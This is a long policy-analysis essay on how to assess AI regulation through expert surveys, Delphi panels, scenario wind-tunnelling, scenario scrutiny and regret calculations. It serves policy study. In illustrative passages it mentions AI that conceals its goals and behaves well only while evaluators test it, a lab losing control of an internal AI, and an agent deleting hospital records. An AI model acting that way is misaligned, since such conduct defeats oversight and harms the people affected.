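1. Write one specific scenario for each threat, including the amount of harm. "AI gives people access to dangerous capabilities" is too broad. "Before the end of 2031, people without specialist training use an AI model to shut down a water supply in Australia, causing at least A$2 billion of damage" is something an expert can put a probability on.

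2. Have other people attack the scenarios before the survey starts. In the British system, groups of outside and government specialists challenge the evidence, including separate groups for cyber, economics and behavioural science. Only after officials agree on a worst case does a central team send departments a spreadsheet and guidance for scoring it, according to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

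3. Give every expert the same short account of current measures, checked by the regulators concerned. Otherwise some will rate the law as it is and others will rate the law as they imagine it. The account should separate gaps in the law from shortages of staff or money.

4. Define "adequate". One possible definition is that current measures would keep the chance of the scenario below 1% over five years. The figure is a political choice, so ministers should set it or the survey should report results for several.

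5. Publish how the experts came to be on the panel, how many refused, and what interests they declared. Report the ratings by field. Include at least one threat that existing regulators are thought to handle well, as a check on whether the panel rates everything as inadequate.

6. Ask each expert to divide 100% among all the severity bands, including no harm, over a single period. The analyst can then calculate an expected loss without guessing what the likelihood refers to. The top band still needs an estimate of its average size, or the problem with "over A$20 billion" will return. A larger study in 2026 took this approach. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) says that it surveyed 272 experts, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how they spread their probabilities over five levels of severity. The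 labels are not comparable with the Australian ones, though. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study's own report, examples of catastrophic harm are over a million deaths or a loss of over US$100 billion.

7. Repeat the ratings for each regulatory option. The 2026 study asked for one set of probabilities with business as usual and another with practical mitigations. With business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of 24 kinds of risk, and with mitigations only five stayed above 10%. An Australian version should go further and test the options separately, with the cost of each beside it. Suppose 84% of experts rate current measures inadequate, 50% say the same of existing law with more money and staff, and 45% say it of an AI act. Most of the improvement would then be available without the act.

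8. Publish each expert's answers without names, and give the results an expiry date. When Good Ancestors cited the 78–93% range in April 2026 as a verdict on "current government measures", the ratings were eight months old, and Australia had since set up an AI Safety Institute that the experts had not been able to take into account.

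## Asking experts to rank regulatory measures

The Australian stress test did not cover remedies, but other researchers have asked experts to compare possible measures. Two panels consulted within months of each other seemed to disagree about audits. In a survey on systemic risks published in late 2024, 76 experts considered 27 measures, and outside audits of models before release were among the three that stood out. In early 2025, 24 American experts placed mandatory audits among the least promising of 11 categories of law and policy. Most of the apparent disagreement probably arose because the researchers asked different questions.

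### How a panel works

In a one-off survey, each expert answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. This is quick and keeps the answers independent, but if two experts disagree, the researchers often can't tell whether the experts hold different views or read the question differently. A Delphi study reduces this problem because experts usually see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds, so someone who misread a definition can correct the mistake. The comments are anonymous, so nobody knows which came from a famous colleague.

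*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts, covers risks rather than remedies, but it illustrates the procedure well. The researchers emailed people from a database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let experts nominate themselves through a form. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The researchers could track responses for only the first two routes, through which they invited 826 people and got 163 completed surveys, about 20%. They warn that self-nominated experts may be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

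Before the first round, six experts tried out the severity scale while thinking aloud. The trial showed that the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, US$10 billion, was too low, because some existing harms cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to US$100 billion but left the top of the "severe" band at US$10 billion, so a loss of US$50 billion fits neither band.

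The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, each expert received charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous comments and a summary of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that language models helped to summarise the comments and that the researchers checked the results. A slanted summary could influence the whole panel, so it was sensible to supply the original comments too. The forms for later rounds came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

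Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. In any Delphi study, a panel can appear to converge only because dissenters dropped out. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the first and last answers of the people who stayed.

Some Delphi studies, known as "Policy Delphis", are meant to bring out disagreements about what a government should do rather than produce agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Governing rapid technological change*. They invited 203 experts on European AI policy in April 2024, of whom 29 answered at least one of two rounds and only 12 answered both. The second questionnaire had new questions and mentioned the earlier results only in general terms, so the study works more like two linked surveys. It can show what the experts thought in mid-2024 but not whether hearing from each other changed their minds.

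Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement. Ojanen and colleagues add the shares of answers on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale and call a total of about 80% high consensus, 70% medium and 60% low. The 2026 study has a stricter rule for its ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to equal the median.

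The choice of rule can change whether a result counts as consensus. In the European study, 80% of experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation (35% "strongly disagree" and 45% "disagree"), 10% were neutral and 10% agreed. The researchers counted this as high consensus, but it fails the stricter rule because only 45% chose the median answer. The study also found high consensus, at 82%, on whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years. Those experts hardly shared an opinion, since half of them thought it unlikely and the other half were neutral.

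### Two rankings of measures

The 27 measures in the systemic risk survey came from a literature review. The survey covered four systemic risks, which are, roughly, harms that could spread through a whole society or economy. Experts judged how well each measure would reduce these risks and whether it was technically feasible. They also chose the combination of measures they preferred.

The three measures that did best were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of experts agreed with each of them in all four risk areas, and each appeared in more than 40% of the preferred combinations. The experts also rated many of the other measures as effective, which is common when people can approve of measures without having to choose between them. The question about combinations is more useful to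 a legislator, because a measure can look good alone but add little to a package that already includes something similar.

The survey now mainly records what experts thought in 2024. They answered more than a year before any model, working alone, completed a simulated attack on a company network.

The American ranking comes from the research organisation RAND. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study carried out in January and February 2025. The 24 experts assessed 11 categories of law and policy on desirability, feasibility and how far each would encourage behaviour that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. They were not optimistic about most of the categories. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory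 safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, gives average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for measures meant to influence AI developers, 3.0 for those meant to influence users who mean no harm and 2.3 for those meant to influence malicious users. That order makes sense, since malicious users are the least likely to respond to a standard or a disclosure scheme. However, ThinkTankWeekly reports a panel of 16 experts, while RAND reports 24. ThinkTankWeekly also reports that the experts found nearly every category of measure desirable, while RAND, in its own summary, describes the desirability of most categories as uncertain. The averages are therefore best treated as provisional, and RAND's account is preferable where the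 two differ.

The European study did not rank a single list of measures, but it asked about several of the same choices.

| | Systemic risk survey | Romanosky and colleagues | Ojanen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published late 2024 | January to February 2025 | Mid-2024 |
| Experts | 76 | 24, based in the US | 29, European |
| Rounds | One | Three | Two, with different questions |
| What experts judged | Effectiveness and technical feasibility | Desirability and feasibility | Desirability, probability, importance or agreement, depending on the question |
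| Rated well | Incident reporting, outside audits, risk assessments | Incentives to disclose risks, voluntary standards | Money and staff for enforcement |
| Rated badly | No measure singled out | Mandatory audits, mandatory standards, restrictions on actors | Continued reliance on industry self-regulation |

The European experts disliked self-regulation, but they were not enthusiastic about new AI laws either. When asked whether the EU should now focus on updating laws for sectors such as health and transport instead of passing more AI-specific ones, 68% agreed or were neutral. Their clearest advice on keeping the AI Act useful as technology changes was to give the authorities enough resources, which 12 of 18 respondents called very important.

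The first two panels also agree more than their headline results suggest, and their real disagreement is about audits. Incident reporting and incentives to disclose risks both give people outside a company more information about what might go wrong.

### Why the rankings differ

The best-supported explanation is that the two groups understood "feasible" differently. In the systemic risk survey, experts judged whether a measure was technically feasible. The RAND panel also considered American politics, and thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely for the next five to ten years. An audit requirement, for example, can be technically straightforward even if Congress would not pass it.

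When Ojanen and colleagues asked experts in their European study about strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, 86% called them desirable, but only just over a quarter thought they were likely. The same people gave both answers, so differences between panels can't explain the gap between desirability and likelihood.

Politics may not be the only obstacle, though. If it were, the RAND panel should have rated mandatory audits highly desirable but infeasible. According to Romanosky and colleagues, the experts were unsure about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories. Some may have doubted that mandatory audits would work, or thought they would cost too much.

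Ratings of political feasibility are also of little use to a government deciding whether to require audits, because they predict the government's own decision. The RAND ranking is more useful to a company or an American state official, who has to plan around what Congress is likely to do. RAND recommends concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government. Political feasibility can also change quickly, as it did in Australia.

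Jurisdiction may also affect experts' answers, but its effect is hard to separate from that of politics. Most of the European experts, who answered in the year the EU adopted its AI Act, rejected reliance on self-regulation. The American experts, whose country had no comparable law, put voluntary standards near the top. Experts may be adjusting their answers to the system they live under, but the comparison is only weak evidence of this because the two panels had different members and answered different questions.

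The composition of the panels is another plausible explanation for their disagreement about audits. The European study had two respondents from industry in the first round and one in the second. Its experts ranked the idea that regulation threatens innovation last among key issues in AI governance, and the researchers suspect that the panel's composition contributed to this. A panel with more people from AI companies might have answered differently. The rankings alone aren't enough to test this explanation. Researchers would need to compare people with similar jobs across the two panels, or give both questionnaires to the same people.

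The wording of the measures probably contributed. A company could arrange "third-party audits" voluntarily, while "mandatory audits" would be required by law. An expert can believe that audits find dangerous flaws but that requiring them would produce superficial audits by unqualified firms. The RAND categories were also broader, and an expert who dislikes one version of a broad category may rate the whole category lower. The European statement about self-regulation similarly combined technical standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice, so it is unclear which of them the 80% objected to.

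The form of a question can change a ranking. The European experts rated citizen participation in AI governance as highly desirable by itself, but put it last when they had to rank it against other priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the risk of overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 20th out of 24 by severity but eighth when experts picked their three greatest concerns. Part of that second difference may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could pick their concerns from the full list.

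The number of rounds is a weaker explanation for the low rank of mandatory audits. The RAND experts became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories by the end of the study, so a single round would probably have produced a more hopeful result. But an equal drop in every category's score would not have changed the order. The extra rounds can explain the low rank only if audits fell further than other measures, and comparing the order after the first and third rounds would show whether they did.

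The feedback may not have caused the experts' growing scepticism. A new American administration took office on 20 January 2025, during the fieldwork, and the experts may have been responding to the news. A control group that answered the same questions three times without seeing anyone else's answers would separate the two effects.

A government could settle the matter fairly cheaply by recruiting one panel and asking three separate questions about each measure: how much it would reduce the risk if companies complied, whether a regulator could enforce it with a stated budget, and how likely parliament is to pass it. Half the panel, chosen at random, could see "outside audits" and the other half "a law requiring outside audits". If the two halves rated risk reduction differently, the wording would be responsible. If the panel rated audits high on risk reduction and low only on the chance of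 passing, politics would be the explanation.

### What a ranking of risks adds

The 2026 study ranks risks rather than regulatory measures. It orders 24 risks by severity and identifies who is exposed to them and who should deal with them. The table lists the five most severe risks for the five years to late 2030, both under business as usual and with "pragmatic" efforts by governments and organisations to reduce them.

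| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
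| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The experts judged the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable, so a government could reasonably begin its gap analyses there. They gave developers of general-purpose models, along with governments and standards bodies, the greatest responsibility for nearly all the risks, and rated users and the general public the most exposed. This supports the view that rules should apply to developers as well as the businesses that use their models. However, the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so a high rating doesn't show whether experts thought developers *could* prevent a harm or only that they *should*.

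The percentages in the table can't be added. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap, as the threats in the stress test did. If the smaller risks led to catastrophe only when the largest one did too, the overall chance would be about 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for the overall chance, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate ratings.

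In the mitigation scenario, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competition, and by about nine for weapons and cyberattacks. These averages don't apply to any particular law, because the researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies, such as better software testing or a licensing system.

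The researchers also point out that higher risks have further to fall. Comparing proportional reductions removes some of that effect. The chance of catastrophe from competition fell by nearly 60%, against about 40% for centralisation of power. One possible reason is that the experts had to imagine governments and organisations making an effort, which assumes the solution to the problem of competition. Competition is dangerous because nobody wants to be the only one to take precautions, so the hard part in reality is getting governments and organisations to make that effort.

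The study has no ratings of individual remedies, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not ask the experts which measures would work, which a government should adopt or what the side effects might be. The publicity is less careful. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the experts "point to" the need for rules and enforcement in addition to voluntary action by developers. Some experts did argue for this in their comments, but the panel never voted on it. Peter Slattery, one of the core researchers, makes this argument himself, according to MIT Sloan. He says competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may become necessary. His argument is reasonable, but the ratings don't show which law would help.

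### Small panels

On a panel of 24, each expert's answer accounts for about four percentage points. If 14 of the 24 favour a measure (58%), the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 76%, so the panel can't show whether most experts agree. If 46 of 76 favour it (61%), the interval runs from about 49% to 71%. Average ratings are also imprecise. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, the average of 24 answers has a standard error of 1/√24, or about 0.2 points, so two measures whose averages differ by 0.1 are effectively tied.

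These calculations treat the panel as a random sample, which it never is, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even in a large panel, the number of experts rating a particular risk can be much smaller than the total. In the 2026 study, experts rated severity only in fields they knew, and the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The intervals for all five risks in the table overlap, and their average severities differ by only 0.05, so the results don't justify concluding that centralisation of power matters less than weapons.

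The usual remedy is to recruit more experts, with quotas for different fields and employers. A cheaper option is to recalculate the ranking many times, each time leaving out a few experts or redrawing the panel at random from its own members. If a measure stays in the top three in nearly every version, a government can rely on that placement. If it moves between second and eighth, the researchers should report a broad middle group instead of an exact order.

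### Agreement and accuracy

Experts can agree because the evidence is good, or because they read the same papers and share the same blind spots. These causes are hard to tell apart in a Delphi study, since the range of answers narrows in later rounds either way. The experts' comments help a little by showing why they changed their answers, and learning a new fact is a better reason than just moving closer to the average.

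The scale can also account for part of the agreement. In the 2026 study, 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the consensus rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but the scale also stops at 5, so an expert who thinks a group is very vulnerable and another who thinks its position is far worse must both choose 5.

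This field is small, and some of the same people worked on several of the studies. Alexander Saeri, the first author of the 2026 study, was one of the 64 experts in the Australian stress test. The 2026 study's contributing authors, many of whom also served on its panel, include Greg Sadler, the stress test's lead author, and Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote the RAND report. There is nothing improper about this, but a reader who counts these as three separate groups of experts will overestimate the support for any conclusion they share.

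The 2026 researchers also acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no proven record of forecasting, and that specialists often think extreme outcomes are more likely than good general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. These estimates are lower than the experts' partly because the tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths instead of one million. General forecasters are not clearly more reliable, though, since superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have.

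Researchers can check experts' accuracy by including some questions that will be settled soon, such as how many frontier developers will report a serious incident in the next year, or whether a given bill will pass by a certain date. Experts who do well on these questions may deserve more weight on the others. This works much better for predictions than for judgements about policy. In five or ten years it will be clear whether the RAND panel was right about Congress, but if no audit law passes, there will be no US evidence on whether a federal one would have worked.

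### Averages of ratings

A five-point scale puts answers in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. The step from "neutral" to "somewhat important" may be much smaller than the step from there to "very important", but an average or a total counts every step as equal. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changes, two of the answers had the same total score.

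| Rating | Technology-neutral definition of AI | Risk-based approach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very important) | 6 experts | 3 experts |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 (not important at all) | 2 | 0 |
| Total score | 65 | 65 |

If "very important" counted as 6 instead of 5, the technology-neutral definition would lead by 71 to 68. If "not important at all" counted as 0 instead of 1, the risk-based approach would lead by 65 to 63. The experts' answers don't show which numbers are right. The totals also don't show that the experts disagreed more about the definition than about the risk-based approach.

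This problem is bigger in the 2026 study's severity scores. "Substantial" harm covers 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" harm up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, and so does a risk with equal chances of substantial and catastrophic harm. The first might have an expected death toll of 1,000, while the second's is at least 500,000. In the results, dangerous capabilities and competition both averaged 3.49, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a chance of catastrophe almost five percentage points higher than competition.

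Even an average of probabilities can mislead when experts disagree widely, as they did about catastrophes in this study. If a quarter of a panel says 70% and everyone else says 4%, the average is 20.5%, which nobody on the panel believes, and the median is 4%, the same as if the worried quarter had also said 4%.

The standard remedy is to publish the full spread of answers, with the median and the share of experts who chose 4 or 5. Researchers who still want an overall score can check whether the options stay in the same order when the gaps between scale points change. Asking experts to rank the options avoids the arithmetic but may force them to invent differences between options they consider equally important. After their first round, Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions because respondents had found some of them difficult and considered many of the options equally important.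 Researchers who use rankings can allow ties.

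## Testing options across different rates of AI progress

In a scenario test, everyone judges each option in the same set of described futures. British civil servants call this wind-tunnelling.

### How a scenario test works

Analysts choose the uncertainties that matter most and combine them into a few distinct futures. They then test each option in each future, record where it fails, and revise it.

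Writing the scenarios is the slowest part of this kind of test. The UK's Government Office for Science consulted over 70 experts for its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. It picked five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing implausible or incoherent combinations left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office replaced that set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

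The British government's worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing* (2024), describes a workshop that takes less than two and a half hours, with one hour for judging the policies. Ideally, each group takes one scenario and decides whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The groups may not change the scenario to make a policy work better, which people who like the policy may be tempted to do. The accompanying template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), uses the verdicts "robust", "modify" and "will not work". The difference between "redundant" and "will not work" matters because a redundant law wastes some money, while a failed one leaves people unprotected. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) also wants participants to ask what might break the policy and which outside events should prompt a change to it.

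The table assesses one option under the five British scenarios. The option is an Australian law requiring developers to have a model independently tested before release if its capabilities exceed a set level. The scenarios are real, but the verdicts are illustrative.

| Scenario for 2030 | What happens | Verdict on the law | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress slows and defences mostly keep pace with attacks | Largely redundant, at modest cost | Let the regulator waive tests for low-risk models |
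| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones and misuse is widespread | Will not work alone, because many developers are out of reach | Add security duties for Australian organisations |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues and allies share safety standards | Modify | Accept tests done under the shared standards |
| Transformation Economy | Progress continues, systems are generally safe, and many people lose their jobs | Robust on safety, no help with jobs | Deal with employment separately |
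| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceals its goals | Will not work alone, because a model may behave well only while evaluators test it | Start oversight before release, including the developer's own use of the model |

The revised law then needs to be tested against all five futures again, because a change that fixes a problem in one may cause a problem in another. Oversight of a developer's own use of its AI, for example, might help in Take-Off, but Australia could hardly impose it on a laboratory in California without American cooperation.

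The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both get the lowest of five scores for capability. They differ mainly in who has the technology and how well defenders cope, and the same law is nearly pointless in one and inadequate in the other. Testing options only against slow, medium and fast progress would miss this difference.

### Futures that go out of date

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four futures, which the second *International AI Safety Report* adopted. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do tasks that take a person hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional digital tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally.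 The paper also includes two variations on each future. In one variation on continued progress, AI is good at digital work only, which would matter far more to a regulator of robots than to a regulator of software.

The evidence behind these scenarios stops in October 2025. In software, where the best models can now often do a day's work, AI has already reached roughly the level that the "slows" future describes for 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD paper assumed. The British set allows for this, since even its lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

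A government that uses an old plateau as its slow case is testing its options against capabilities that AI has already surpassed. This makes existing law look better than it should, because existing law usually does best in the slow case.

### Twenty options and five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has applied the method to a long list of policies. The five futures it uses are Plateau, Big AI (a few companies dominate), Arms Race (the United States and China compete), Diplomacy (an incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international cooperation) and Takeoff (AI automates its own improvement).

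According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members independently scored each of more than forty candidate options from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability and difficulty. To assess robustness, they noted the futures in which an option would be particularly valuable and any in which it might backfire. They also stated their overall confidence in each option, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept 20 options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw significant downsides in particular futures, so an option could go unflagged even if two thought it would do serious damage in Takeoff.

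Most of the 20 are investments or economic reforms, such as building computing infrastructure and hiring AI experts into government, but two deal directly with AI regulation. CFG judged simplifying the EU's digital laws most valuable in Big AI and Plateau and only moderately valuable in Takeoff. It judged promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global baseline critical in Big AI and Diplomacy, but warned that in Takeoff the code might need stricter measures alongside it. On the British template, that would probably count as "modify" for Takeoff. CFG calls the option robust because it is useful in every scenario, which is a weaker standard than being sufficient in all of them.

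CFG also says that it preferred robust, politically tractable options to ones that are highly specific to one scenario or politically difficult. This is a sensible way to find steps a government can take now, but it disfavors strict rules on developers, which may be unpopular and matter mainly if progress is fast. An option that helps in only a few scenarios can still be worthwhile, as fire insurance is, so an option's absence from CFG's list doesn't show that it is bad.

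The exercise has smaller problems too. CFG wrote the futures, compiled the options and also scored them. It scored the options one at a time, although it insists that they work as a system and warns against picking only some of them. Its conclusion lists simplifying digital law among six "very urgent" options, but CFG gave that option two stars out of three for urgency. CFG calls the scores indicative, and its list is probably best read as the considered opinion of seven informed people.

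### Telling the story step by step

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, proposes a different test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Supporters of a policy have to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives. Unlike wind-tunnelling, which compares options across several futures, scenario scrutiny is meant to find hidden problems in a single plan.

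The group's example is liability law, which makes developers pay for harm their AI causes. In its scenario, an American company uses a powerful AI system internally to speed up its research and isn't sure the system shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the American company continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it loses the race. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that choice. The group accepts that liability could still help with other dangers, such as malicious use, or as one part of a larger package.

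The test also works on modest rules. Suppose Australia requires developers to report serious incidents within three days. In the story, a hospital's AI agent deletes patient records, and the hospital blames a member of staff. The developer sees nothing unusual, so it reports nothing, and the following week two more hospitals install the same agent. The drafters put the reporting duty on the developer, but the hospital had the information. Requiring hospitals to tell the developer or regulator about suspected failures as well would fix this problem.

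The AI Futures Project has used the method on its own proposals. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It therefore went back and added a crash programme to develop that technology before the pause. The finished scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through rival plans in nearly as much depth, which makes them hard to compare with this one.

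A detailed story can also make one path look more necessary than it is. In *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Less than a month after it was published, four of the people who worked on it wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that it might be better to start with domestic regulation. The change is to their credit, but it shows that even a heavily scrutinized plan may not be the best one.

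The AI Futures Project itself warns that people overestimate the likelihood of a future they have imagined in detail. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of happening. Supporters who have written one story in which their policy works still need to test the policy in others.

### Calculating regret

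Calculating regret helps a government choose between an option that is slightly bad in every future and one that is excellent in most but terrible in one, when verdicts such as "robust" and "modify" don't settle the choice. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) traces the approach to work by Abraham Wald in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1951.

The following example uses invented losses. A loss combines the harm from AI with the cost of the law on a single scale, such as billions of dollars. The "law with a trigger" imposes strict duties only when a measurable condition is met, and the "strict act" imposes them immediately.

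| Option | Loss if progress is slow | Loss if progress is fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 2 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Law with a trigger | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 | **3** |
| Strict act now | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

To calculate regret, the analyst takes the smallest loss in each column (2 if progress is slow, 9 if it is fast) and subtracts it from every loss in that column. If progress is fast, existing law has a regret of 20 − 9 = 11. Under the minimax regret rule, the analyst chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the law with a trigger, although it is not the best option in either future.

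A more cautious government might minimise the largest *loss* instead. The options' largest losses are 20, 12 and 9, so it would choose the strict act, which has the 9. The strict act does less well under minimax regret because fast progress causes large losses whatever the government does, and only the avoidable part of a loss counts as regret.

A government could also set a maximum acceptable loss. If the maximum is 12, both the law with a trigger and the strict act are robust. If it is 10, only the strict act is, and if it is 8, no option is. Whether an option is robust therefore depends on the maximum, which the government should preferably set before seeing the table.

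Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody wants can change which option wins, which is a weakness of the method. Suppose someone adds a complete ban on new models, with a loss of 15 if progress is slow and 4 if it is fast. The lowest loss under fast progress is now 4, so the largest regrets become 16 for existing law, 8 for the law with a trigger, 5 for the strict act and 13 for the ban. The strict act now wins, although its losses and those of the law with a trigger have not changed. An advocate could exploit this by adding an extreme option to the list. Analysts should therefore recalculate the result with each option removed in turn, as they would with each criterion in weighted scoring.

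The label "low-regret" has also become popular without the calculations needed to support it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents proposals by staff of IFP, an American think tank. One is that Congress should ensure enough electrical capacity to sustain American leadership in AI. That may well be wise, but if AI progress stalled, the country could end up paying for power stations it didn't need. Whether this regret is low depends on the futures considered and on what else the money could have bought.

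Researchers have also used regret in formal models of AI policy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that decides how a developer must divide its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The regulator must choose a fixed division before it knows how safety research works. Gan finds that committing early causes little loss in most of the cases tested. The exception is when safety research also makes AI more capable, because this changes how much loss the rule causes.

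Gan's model also shows that people who disagree strongly about the chance of catastrophe, the model's most disputed number, could still agree on a rule if they accept the rest of the model. The starting assumption is a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, lowers it to 51%. If the starting chance is only 25%, the same rule lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

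*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives some theoretical support to laws with a trigger. It models a regulator that doesn't know what a developer might learn about a technology's harms and benefits. In this model, limits on development that change with the regulator's own beliefs give the best worst-case guarantee. A real law with a trigger comes close to this only if the regulator keeps learning and can change the limit quickly.

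### Whether to attach probabilities

The regret table treats slow and fast progress alike, however likely each is. If fast progress has probability *p*, the expected losses are:

- existing law: 2(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 2 + 18*p*
- law with a trigger: 3(1 − *p*) + 12*p* = 3 + 9*p*
- strict act now: 6(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 6 + 3*p*

Existing law is best when *p* is below 1/9, or about 11%. The law with a trigger is best between 1/9 and 1/2, and the strict act is best above 1/2. Using regrets instead of losses gives the same answers, because in each future the analyst subtracts the same number from every option's loss. *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) likewise notes that once a monopoly regulator has probabilities, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected benefit.

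Neither the OECD nor the UK Government Office for Science assigns probabilities to its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, report that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work and notes that the real future may mix several scenarios or move from one to another. This possibility is a reason for modesty and also a technical obstacle, since probabilities can only add up to 100% if the scenarios don't overlap.

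However, when the futures have no stated probabilities, readers will often count how many of them an option works in, which gives every future the same weight. Progress stalls or slows in two of the OECD's four futures, two of the five British ones and one of CFG's five. An option that works only when progress is slow would therefore work in 50%, 40% or 20% of the futures, depending on which set the analyst used, even though nobody chose those percentages as forecasts.

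The most practical compromise is to publish the break-even points. In the example, experts who put the chance of fast progress anywhere from 15% to 45% should all choose the law with a trigger, so they don't need to agree on the exact figure. If their estimates fall on both sides of 50%, the disagreement is worth discussing. To ask experts about these chances properly, analysts need futures that don't overlap. They could define slow and fast progress by a single measure, such as the length of software task that AI can finish 80% of the time in 2030. Hobbs and colleagues already chart their four futures on that measure. Recent forecasts have mostly been too low, so it also makes sense to check the choice at a higher *p* than the experts' median.

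### Forecasts that depend on a law

The losses in such a table could come from conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely something is if a stated condition holds. An early attempt to use them for AI policy was a two-day workshop held in 2023 by Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters and specialists in AI and policy. They considered four possible futures for 2030, ranging from a lasting limit on AI development to human extinction, and identified the developments that might lead to each.

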